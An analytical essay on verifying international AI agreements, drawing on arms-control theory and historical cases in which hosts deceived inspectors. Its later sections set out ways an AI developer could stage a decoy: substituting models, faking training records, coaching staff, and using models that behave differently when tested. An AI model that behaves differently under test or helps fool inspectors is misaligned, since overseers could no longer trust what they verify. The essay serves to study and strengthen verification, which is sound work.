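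Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without leaks, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and does not require perfect monitoring. They reason that a state under perfect observation gains no head start by cheating, so both sides may as well save the cost of the race. This depends on their assumption that a period is too short for much arming to succeed. In the example, if λ were 0.14, the required detection rate would exceed 1, and even perfect monitoring would fail because B would too often finish before A could respond.

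In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that both arm and inspect, and the main results still hold. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, there is no mutual deal. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore have to be safe enough for both, even if one of them had much less to hide.

### Warships and an empty cupboard

Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited the great powers' large warships without providing for inspections. Coe and Vaynman treat these as closed deals. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about a new one before long. Small breaches of the tonnage limits might escape notice but hardly mattered.

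The same powers failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. Reservists looked like civilians, and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspection could have helped, because the Allies had supervised German disarmament after the First World War and both Britain and France thought this had worked. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused.

Britain was hiding weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried about France as well as about potential enemies. Britain had guaranteed French security under the Locarno treaty, and French inspectors might have concluded that the guarantee was worthless. (The United States had a similar concern about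 what Japanese inspectors would learn of its defences in the Philippines.)

The model includes only two states, so it leaves out the damage to its alliance that Britain feared. An AI developer that had fallen behind might refuse inspectors for much the same reason, if its investors or its government believed it was level with its rivals. A refusal would then be poor evidence that the developer had a secret method to protect.

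### Test bans and missiles

Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 estimate in which the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. The CIA also tried to work out which side would gain more from "collateral" information, such as the quality of equipment and the standard of training.

Negotiations on a nuclear test ban stalled over how many on-site inspections to allow. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union accepted some visits in principle but regarded mandatory inspections as a cover for espionage. By early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering up to three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. The treaty the two sides signed that year left out underground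 tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

Each additional visit would have made a secret test riskier and given foreigners another look at Soviet territory, so the dispute fits the model. But it also looks like ordinary haggling. Evidence that Soviet officials considered three visits safe and seven dangerous would make the fit more convincing. The model gets some support from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in which the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in a place where they posed no threat to its military secrets. This suggests that it did not object to inspections on principle.

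Missile talks give a cleaner comparison. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept the inspections either, because inspectors might learn how American warheads were designed. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, an interim limit on strategic missile launchers, verified by satellite. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

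Satellites may not explain all of it. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the 1964 freeze would have locked in a Soviet disadvantage in numbers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that long-range missiles later became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the 1970s the superpowers kept missiles in underground silos at isolated ranges, while their civilian space centres launched liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change did not depend on better satellites. All three changes came before SALT I, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

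The first talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) failed, but later talks on the same missiles succeeded. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could lose track of them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union replied that these would expose its weapons' strengths and weaknesses. Later in the decade, as agreement drew nearer, American officials considered what Soviet inspectors could see under the same rule, including stealth technology and advanced radar. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA advised dropping on-site inspections altogether.

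From 1986 the United States proposed narrower inspections, with continuous access to a single production site and a sensor at the gate designed to avoid revealing secrets about other missiles. The Soviet position was changing too. At an August 1986 Politburo meeting on inspections of conventional forces, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that those who resisted had mostly been trying to hide inadequacies. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access inside the factories, which was more than the Americans wanted. The two countries signed the treaty that December.

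In the model's terms, a better procedure reduced the leak, and political leaders decided they had overestimated it. The second change is awkward for the theory because Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of a trade-off largely from what officials said about it, and officials who want an agreement have a motive to call the risks small. Officials who don't want one can demand inspections they expect the other side to reject. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes did this to gain the moral high ground.

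Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their cases, including Iraq's, account for about 40 per cent of all military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how often the trade-off caused arms control to fail.

### Which technologies make the trade-off worse

The leak also depends on how inspectors collect information. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) proposes judging a new technology by three factors: how much it improves unilateral monitoring, whether it allows demonstrable control, and how it affects concealment.

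Better unilateral monitoring makes agreements easier, because a state already observed from space reveals nothing more by signing. For AI, satellites help with limits on things they can find, such as large data centres, but much less with a cap on training runs, which they cannot see.

Demonstrable control means that the inspecting state can limit what a tool collects and prove to the other side that it has done so. A host can choose a human inspector's route but can't control where the inspector looks or check what they remember. A fixed camera is better because both sides can agree on its resolution and line of sight in advance. Proof may harm the inspecting state, however, if it has to reveal how an advanced sensor works. Vaynman therefore sees advantages in old, well-understood equipment and in tools the rivals develop together.

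If an AI system analysed inspection data, the inspected state could not easily tell what the system might infer from small pieces of information, and the inspecting state would be reluctant to reveal its algorithms. Vaynman expects AI to help states monitor each other unilaterally but to make agreements less likely overall. Some of her evidence is dated, such as how easily people could fool the image classifiers of the time, but her point about control applies at least as much to a more capable system.

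A state has less to fear from inspectors if it can better hide secrets unrelated to the inspection. But if violations become easier to hide, inspectors have to ask for more access. More efficient training methods have this effect because they leave a cheating state with less computing to hide.

Vaynman and Volpe classify the technology that a treaty would limit. Distinguishability is the ease of telling military from civilian uses. It depends on physical appearance, on whether military and civilian versions follow the same development path, on how states deploy them and on how quickly one can become the other. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. It tends to be high when a technology is cheap and has many uses, and it makes inspections riskier because more unrelated secrets lie nearby. Vaynman and Volpe assess 24 weapon technologies and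 find four patterns:

| | Niche | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from 1970 | Inspections reveal too much, so states rely on intelligence or limited access: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can tolerate intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements: drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons |

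General-purpose AI would fall in the dead zone. Its civilian and military uses share the same chips, a developer can switch between them without altering the building, and the technology is spreading through both armies and economies. The historical evidence for this placement is indirect, though, because Vaynman and Volpe leave out technologies that only enhance other weapons, as much military AI does. They acknowledge that most of the excluded technologies would also fall in the dead zone, but suspect that states have simply had little to gain by limiting them.

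A treaty could avoid part of the problem by limiting only large training runs, and not the modification of finished models for military use. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes a long time and needs a few large plants, while weapons work is quick and could take place at many military bases. Large training runs resemble production. Modifying a finished model for military use is closer to weapons work, and to find it inspectors would need access to sites that are far more sensitive.

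A cap on all large training runs would also mean that inspectors don't have to decide what a run is for. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the 1930s. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, so that nobody had to tell a lorry from a military transport. The economic damage would have been absurd. A compute cap would be less drastic, but it would still stop some valuable civilian projects, and the model does not include this loss.

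The amount of monitoring needed also depends on how high the cap is. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon changes the balance of power less. If a cap allowed both sides to keep capable models, a single illegal model would probably give the cheater a smaller advantage, and inspectors could tolerate a lower detection rate.

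### Other explanations for the lack of agreements

Historians have often blamed domestic politics, particularly hawks who reject any treaty they consider unverifiable. Coe and Vaynman reply that if monitoring did not weaken the inspected party, governments could adopt as much of it as the hawks demanded. This argument applies to hawks who sincerely worry about cheating, but not to those who oppose any agreement with an enemy.

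Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement*, her book on about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, that political upheaval in a rival state can also make an agreement more likely. When the rival's leadership changes, a state that had been sure the rival would cheat has reason to doubt this and take a chance on a deal. She calls this "risking", and it requires intensive monitoring, which brings back the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting security. States that had trusted each other informally respond to upheaval by "hedging" with a written agreement and light monitoring. The INF talks fit the risking pattern, with new leaders in Moscow and a president weakened by scandal in Washington.

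Other scholars emphasise the pursuit of superiority. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state that wants to stay ahead should still prefer to do so at the lowest cost, and a deal can preserve its lead. But they assume that both sides know and agree on the values in the model. In the worked case, the dispute is worth 10, and conflict is worth 8 to A and 1 to B, which leaves a surplus of 1. If B believed it would do well in a race and put its own value at 3, the two sides together would expect 11, and no deal could satisfy both, even if inspections leaked nothing. Rivals in AI could easily disagree in this way, since neither can be sure how quickly the other will improve or how much a lead will be worth.

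A leader may also have no interest in restraint. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss this, but it may be the simplest explanation for why there is no AI treaty today. As long as President Trump opposes restraining AI, the lack of inspections is weak evidence for the trade-off, because the talks haven't reached the stage where it would matter.

### Where AI may break the model's assumptions

In the model, arming has a cost for B, and its only benefit is a stronger position. But AI developers sell what they build, so a forbidden AI model might earn its developer a profit. If each attempt brought in 0.05 instead of costing 0.05, the minimum detection rate in the worked case would rise from 0.72 to 0.84, and A's highest possible conflict value would fall from 8.26 to 8.14.

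Coe and Vaynman also assume that successful arming becomes visible at once, because a newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. But a state with an exceptional hacking model has reason to keep it secret, since its rival could otherwise start repairing the weaknesses the model exploits. The state could also use the secret model to develop the next one. Its rival might then learn of its success much too late, and could never be sure of responding to suspected cheating before the state was armed.

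In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors may miss a violation but never report one that didn't happen. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because an honest state may be punished anyway. Inspectors who have to decide whether a burst of computing was a forbidden training run or ordinary customer traffic could raise quite a few false alarms.

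The model assumes that B can recover its earlier position by ending inspections, which seems to be the assumption least suited to AI. It is plausible for mobile missiles, because B can move them after inspectors learn where they are. But B cannot take back a training method that an inspector has learned, so it would have to count that loss as permanent before admitting the first inspector.

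## What past inspections show about staged visits and spying

In the 1990s, Iraq deceived United Nations weapons inspectors for years, and American intelligence used the same inspections to spy on Iraq. Both fears that hinder a treaty therefore have some basis. Other hosts have staged entire visits, but in a few cases access has cleared an innocent party.

### Theresienstadt

The clearest example of a staged visit comes from outside weapons inspection, at Theresienstadt, a ghetto and transit camp that the SS ran in German-occupied Czechoslovakia. After the Germans deported more than 450 Jews there from Denmark in late 1943, Danish officials pressed for permission to see them. The SS agreed, and on 23 June 1944 it received two Danes and Maurice Rossel, a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

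The visitors to Theresienstadt saw freshly painted houses, gardens, shops and a playground. The SS had planned the route and told prisoners how to behave. In May it had sent some 7,500 people to Auschwitz so that Theresienstadt would look less crowded. Rossel had no chance to question prisoners without the SS listening. He wrote a favourable report, which described the camp as a final destination from which the Germans did not normally send people on. They had already deported tens of thousands from there, and they sent about 18,000 more to Auschwitz that autumn. Survivors' accounts and transport records later showed what the SS had hidden from the visitors.

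Checking a list of April's residents against the people present in June would have exposed the May deportations to Rossel. A closer look at the streets would not have helped him much, because the place and its inhabitants were real.

### German rearmament after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied control commissions had the right to go anywhere in Germany. They visited barracks and factories and supervised the destruction of many weapons.

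The army hid some weapons and trained extra men in Germany. Germany moved other forbidden work abroad, where the commissions had no right to inspect. From 1925 it trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and it later opened a tank school near Kazan. A firm in the Netherlands kept German submarine designers employed.

In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed part of the cooperation with the Soviet Union, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann attacked it in the Reichstag. The Allies withdrew their military inspectors the following month anyway, and the school at Lipetsk stayed open until 1933.

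The Allies' belief that their supervision had worked, which Coe and Vaynman rely on, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Even inspectors with unlimited access to Germany could not have seen Lipetsk, because it was in the Soviet Union.

### The Soviet germ laboratories

The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons research through Biopreparat, which it presented as a civilian organisation. According to the National Security Archive, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in late October 1989 and began to describe the scale of the work. The American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with this information, and in 1990 he invited both countries to visit Biopreparat's sites.

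David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The two sides first negotiated at length over how long the team could stay, what it could record and where each site's boundaries lay. The Soviet authorities used the delay to clean up the laboratories and prepare cover stories.

In January 1991 the team visited four institutes. At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep it out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the milling machines ground salt. Pasechnik had worked in Leningrad, and the visitors had chosen all four sites because he knew them well, so they could compare each explanation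 with his account.

A second defector, Kantajan Alibekov, had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and one of the hosts who accompanied the visitors. He later confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived them before and during the visits. In September 1992 Russia admitted that it had violated the ban on biological weapons until March of that year, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992).

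The same month, Russia, Britain and the United States concluded the Trilateral Agreement. Russia promised access to any non-military biological site at any time, provided visitors respected commercial secrets. British and American officials visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament. The Russians defined a site by its legal identity, so the team could not fully explore neighbouring facilities at Berdsk and Omutninsk, which it could have entered only by giving up visits elsewhere.

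Even so, at three of the four sites the visitors found signs of banned work since 1975, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. They found no conclusive proof. Kelly considered Biopreparat only the periphery of the programme, but the visitors never got into the military sites. The process gradually stopped, and a Russian letter of April 1996 went unanswered.

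Kelly concluded that restricted access works only if the host cooperates closely. Visitors judge a locked room by the host's explanation for it, and these visitors had already heard the one about the salt. The problem remained in a 2001 American proposal, under which a state suspected after a disease outbreak would have had to admit investigators but would have kept control of the area. Rissanen (2002) judged this inadequate in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*.

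Moscow also insisted on return visits. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, Soviet inspectors saw derelict weapons-filling lines from the American programme that had ended in 1969, and claimed that the United States had only mothballed its capability. The drug company Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly doubted that the visits threatened those secrets, but he counted the industry's reaction among the reasons the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001.

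### Iraq and the chicken-feed factory

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq complied, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Few inspectors have had stronger rights on paper. They could go to any location without notice, copy documents, interview people, take samples and photograph the country from the air, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor.

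Iraq said its Al Hakam plant made protein for chicken feed and a bacterial insecticide for crops. The products inspectors saw there were professionally made, according to the Middle East Policy Council. Several sources later told the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had done the insecticide work as cover for the equipment. An internal UNSCOM report in 1994 ruled out weapons production at Al Hakam, which infuriated some inspectors, according to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare. Iraq later said the plant had produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990.

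UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) shows that inspectors were already asking Iraq about imported growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, before the defection that is often credited with the discovery. Iraq could not account for the media. On 1 July 1995, it admitted to an offensive programme but denied that it had put any agent into weapons. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled Baghdad for Jordan on 7 August. On 17 August, Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Three days later, an Iraqi general suggested that the inspectors, on their way to the airfield, stop at a farm, where they found well over half a million pages of documents in a locked chicken house.

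The inspectors forced the first admission, and the defection forced a much larger one. Iraq put all the blame on Hussein Kamel, saying he had hidden the information from his own government. A host can stage even a genuine archive by removing the important boxes, and UNSCOM doubted that the papers were complete because they included nothing from the Ministry of Defence or the headquarters of the arms industry.

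The documents and the new admissions contradicted much of what UNSCOM had believed. Iraq had described its work on the nerve agent VX as a laboratory project that ran from April 1987 to September 1988. UNSCOM now concluded that the work had started by May 1985, lasted until December 1990 and reached industrial scale. Iraq had also reported destroying 89 missiles in 1991, but the real number was 83. Overstating the count by six helped Iraq hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles.

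Physical evidence exposed other false statements. Aerial photographs of the sites where Iraq claimed to have destroyed missile launchers showed UNSCOM no destruction on the stated dates. Iraq had coached the staff whom inspectors interviewed to support those dates, and then changed them. In 1998 laboratories found traces of broken-down nerve agent, in particular VX, on fragments of warheads that Iraq said had never held a chemical agent, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999).

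In the same letter, UNSCOM acknowledged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. UNSCOM had generally based its favourable findings on Iraq's declarations, which it took at face value. Monitoring of known equipment worked better. In 1995, for example, cameras recorded Iraqi staff using missile machinery that UNSCOM had told them to stop using. UNMOVIC concluded that the monitoring had essentially prevented Iraq from reviving the banned programmes while inspectors were in the country.

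When Iraq finally told the truth, it was also very difficult to confirm, because in 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons without the international supervision that the Security Council required. UNSCOM later dug up fragments and asked for paperwork, but often could not establish how much Iraq had destroyed. A developer that deleted a forbidden model without witnesses would have the same trouble proving that no copy remained.

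### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen deceived inspectors with its diesel cars rather than with a staged site. To sell the cars in the United States, it had to show that they emitted no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Regulators tested such cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds, and the Volkswagens passed. Their software tracked the steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on when these matched a test and turned them down on the road.

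In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable instruments in three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, or up to about 2.5 grams per mile, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, from a different manufacturer, mostly complied, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation.

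Volkswagen blamed technical problems and started a recall, but California's regulators tested repaired cars and still found excessive emissions. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained software to defeat the test, but only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road and that about 482,000 of them were in the United States. Volkswagen said around 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

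The car would have kept passing laboratory tests of the same kind. The university's measurements worked because the software could not detect the test, which is harder to achieve with AI models that recognise tests.

### Inspectors who served as spies

UNSCOM depended on the governments that most wanted to know about Iraq. UNMOVIC explains that national governments supplied most of the experts and kept paying their salaries, and that only a few states could provide satellite images and suitable laboratories. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had placed agents and equipment in UN inspection teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, add that the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

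Iraq had promised access for disarmament, but some of that access went to a government that was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman argue that this explains why Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after suspending its weapons programmes, which it had done by 1996. Inspectors had good reason to search the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also had good reason to question the Special Security Organisation, which hid the weapons programmes, but it also ran his bodyguards. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime.

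The recordings are good evidence that the fear was real. The choice of sites is weaker evidence, because Iraq would have blocked the same sites if it had still been hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman's claim that Iraq had nothing to hide also needs qualifying. In July 1998 an inspector found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took it from him and, according to UNSCOM, had still not returned it by January 1999. Even if Iraq had no weapons left, it may have wanted to hide its past, and it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. The trade-off between proof and security probably explains a good part of the obstruction, but it is much harder to establish Coe and Vaynman's further conclusion that there would have been no war without this trade-off.

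American officials mostly took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was hiding weapons, which was wrong, although some intelligence analysts suggested that it might also be protecting the regime. Coe and Vaynman recount that the intelligence community's conclusion in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had concealed its work so well before, analysts did not expect to find direct evidence and were not reassured when they found none. Inspectors had earlier been too ready to believe Iraq, and governments later refused to believe its denial even though it was largely true.

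### Access that dispelled a suspicion

In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of talks, North Korea agreed in March 1999 to admit an American team. In May the team found a large, unfinished complex of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor for making plutonium or plant for extracting it, and that the tunnels were poorly suited to either. The Americans visited again a year later and found nothing new.

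The empty rooms proved little, because North Korea had months to remove equipment before the visits. The size and layout of the tunnels were better evidence, because North Korea could not easily have changed them. But the visits cleared only one mountain. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at a different site.

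The Trilateral process produced a smaller success in March 1994, when Russian inspectors visited Evans Medical in Liverpool because they suspected it of making anthrax. Kelly, a British official, recounts that the company had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. In his assessment, the company, with help from government advisers, comfortably met the Russians' requests and showed that it had never done forbidden work. He does not report what the Russians concluded. Still, the company could support its innocent explanation, while the institute with the salt grinders could not support its own.

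### What exposed the deceptions

Nobody uncovered any of these deceptions from a guided tour alone. Investigators needed evidence that the host did not control, or had left behind before knowing what they would ask. In Iraq, this evidence included aerial photographs, records of imported growth media and chemical residue on scrap metal. In the Volkswagen case, it came from instruments carried in the boot of a car. Visits were still useful because hosts made specific claims that investigators could check. Iraq's claim that a plant made chicken feed helped inspectors more than silence would have, because a feed plant would not need the missing growth media.

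Defectors were valuable partly because they could tell inspectors where to look and which explanations to doubt. They could also give evidence in a suspected country's favor. Hussein Kamel told UNSCOM's chairman and a senior IAEA inspector in Jordan that nuclear work had stopped but that the blueprints still existed on microfiche, according to UNSCOM's record of the interview. Coe and Vaynman attribute his defection to a family quarrel, the kind of event a treaty can't plan for. A treaty can, however, arrange in advance for other kinds of evidence, such as delivery records from suppliers or measurements at times that the host can't predict.

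These deceptions also took years to expose. Iraq maintained its false account of Al Hakam for four years, even though inspectors had extraordinary rights, and Volkswagen sold cars with the software for about six. By comparison, a large AI training run can finish in a few months.

These cases may also make deception look easier to catch than it is, because nobody can study a deception that succeeded completely. Suppose states run 40 secret programmes. Twenty are large, with many staff and records, and each has a 60 per cent chance of exposure. The other twenty are small and careful, with a 10 per cent chance each. On average, historians would learn of 12 large programmes and 2 small ones. They might conclude that secret programmes are usually large and that someone always reveals them, even though 26 of the 40, most of them small, remained unknown.

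The fall of governments also distorts the record. Nazi Germany and Saddam's Iraq lost wars, and the Soviet Union collapsed, which gave investigators access to papers and witnesses that a surviving government would have withheld. Kelly wrote in 2002 that the military part of the Russian programme remained concealed.

The record may also exaggerate how often hosts cheat. Historians rarely write about inspections that find nothing wrong, and Kumchang-ri is well known mainly because the suspicion had already become a diplomatic crisis. The cases can show how hosts have deceived inspectors and what gave the hosts away, but they can't be used to estimate how often hosts cheat or how likely inspectors are to catch them.

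## How an AI project could show inspectors a decoy

The hosts in these cases had to repaint houses, clean out laboratories or write software for millions of cars. An AI developer may have much less to disguise. A model is a file, and inspectors who test one copy cannot see whether customers or soldiers use the same one. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with inspections under the 1987 missile treaty. The banned Soviet SS-20 had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons. A model's weights and code give no outward sign of what it will do. Inspectors can compare two files exactly, but this helps only if they know which file is in use.

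### Five kinds of decoy

The table sorts kinds of staged access by what is false about each. A developer could combine several kinds, for example by showing inspectors a substitute model and training records that match it.

| What is false | What inspectors observe | What they wrongly conclude | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrepresentative site | A real data centre or office that follows the rules | The whole project follows the rules | Between this site and the rest of the developer's work |
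| A substituted or weakened model | A model that passes its tests | The model in use is safe | Between the tested weights and the weights in use |
| Selected or invented training records | A consistent log of a permitted training run | That run produced the model | Between the log, the computation and the weights |
| Coached staff | Engineers whose accounts agree | The accounts are independent and true | Between the accounts and evidence the developer doesn't control |
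| A genuine model that behaves differently when tested | Good behaviour from the right weights | The model will behave the same way in use | Between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use |

Some decoys need more accomplices than others. A developer that passes off one tidy site as the whole project has to keep everyone who works elsewhere away from the inspectors, or trust them to stay quiet. Swapping one model for another may need only the few engineers who control the servers. Baker and colleagues note that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. If each accomplice has an independent 2 per cent chance of telling the inspectors, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent with 50 accomplices and 10 per cent with five. Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small among the ways to defeat whistleblowers.

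Coached witnesses can all give the same false date, as Iraq's witnesses did. Inspectors therefore have to check what staff tell them against records the developer did not write, such as a power company's bills.

The IAEA uses comparisons of this kind to judge whether the sites it sees are representative. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the agency checks three streams of information against each other: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and other material, such as news reports, trade journals and tips from other governments. She assesses whether each of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI. A public database of open-source information looks feasible soon, because nobody needs a developer's permission to build one. A complete hardware inventory for each data centre would be more useful against a decoy site, but she rates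 its feasibility as low because it requires a central body with the power to demand it.

### From the computation to the model in use

To rely on a test, inspectors have to establish that a particular computation produced the model they tested and that this same model is the one in use.

Suppose a treaty bans the use of any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and inspectors have a test for this ability that is always right. A developer has one model, A, that lacks the ability and another, B, that has it. The developer submits A, which passes, and then puts B into service, so the inspectors have learned nothing about the model in use.

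If 30 of 100 developers use a model like B, and 20 of those 30 submit a harmless substitute, the perfect test catches only the 10 that submit the real model. Of the 90 developers that pass, 20, or 22 per cent, are using a dangerous model. With a worse test that misses one dangerous model in ten, inspectors who could make sure that they always tested the model in use would catch 27 of the 30. Of the 73 developers that passed, only 3, or 4 per cent, would be using a dangerous model. In this example, inspectors gain far more from securing the link between the model tested and the model in use than from perfecting the test.

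Inspectors who verify one link can still be deceived about another. If the treaty caps training compute instead, the developer can openly submit and deploy model B but attach the training log of model A, which stayed under the cap. The inspectors examine the right weights and correctly confirm that they are in use, but mistake A's training history for B's.

The links also have to hold over time and for every copy. Developers update their models often, and any further training after the test produces new weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that monitoring all copies of a deployed model is difficult, and suggests securing the weights so that they cannot leave a data centre that inspectors watch closely. To check that a tested model is authentic, it proposes running the model in a protected part of the chip and confirming that the code and weights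 match those used in training or deployment. It warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state.

Baker and colleagues divide the work differently. Inspectors have to check that:

- the developer really did the training and other computing it declared;
- the declared models, data and code comply with the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
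- no undeclared data centres exist.

The first two checks concern what the developer shows, and the last two concern what it may have left out. A rational cheat will target the weakest check. If inspectors have a 95, 90, 95 and 15 per cent chance of catching a violation at the four points, their overall chance is about 15 per cent, even though the average is about 74 per cent. Baker and colleagues qualify this by noting that a developer might avoid the weakest check because that form of cheating costs too much, and that it might combine several small violations that no single check would catch.

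No treaty inspection of AI has taken place, so the evidence comes from commercial services, laboratory experiments and developers' own safety tests. Few of these involved an opponent with a government's resources.

### Which model is answering?

In the best-known case of testers receiving a different model, the developer made only a limited effort to hide it. LMArena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which put it second in the ranking. But Meta had entered a different model, an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, as its announcement briefly mentioned. After complaints, LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The released version ranked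 around 32nd when LMArena added it.

The votes were genuine, but they were for a model that the public could not download. People noticed because they could run the released weights and see that the answers had a different style. If Meta had kept the weights secret, outsiders would have had much less to compare.

Customers who buy access to a model over the internet face a similar problem. They send a question, receive text and have to trust that the advertised model wrote it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The auditor puts the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates

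D = S(service, service) + S(copy, copy) − 2 × S(service, copy),

where S is the average similarity between two answers, measured by how many positions hold the same word fragment. If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers within a set do, and D should be close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.3 within each set but 0.2 between them, D is 0.2. The auditor then works out whether chance alone could easily produce a value that large.

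Using about ten answers to each of 25 questions, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting changes such as a hidden watermark or weights stored at lower precision, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) that offered four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A provider can also change the answers by compressing the weights to save money or through a software error, so the result does not show that those 11 endpoints ran a different model.

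*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found stronger signs of substitution among "shadow" services, which resell access to models in places where the developers don't offer it. The study tested eight models on each of three services, 24 endpoints in all, by asking each endpoint a set of chosen questions and finding the known model whose answers were closest. Eleven endpoints (45.83 per cent) matched a different model from the one advertised. Two that claimed to offer GPT-5 most resembled a small open model, GLM-4-9B. But one that advertised GPT-5-mini looked more like the larger GPT-5, so some of the mismatches may have had causes other than saving money.

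Zhang and colleagues also built six endpoints, three honest and three dishonest, to measure how often the methods err. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67 per cent and missed 18.67 per cent.

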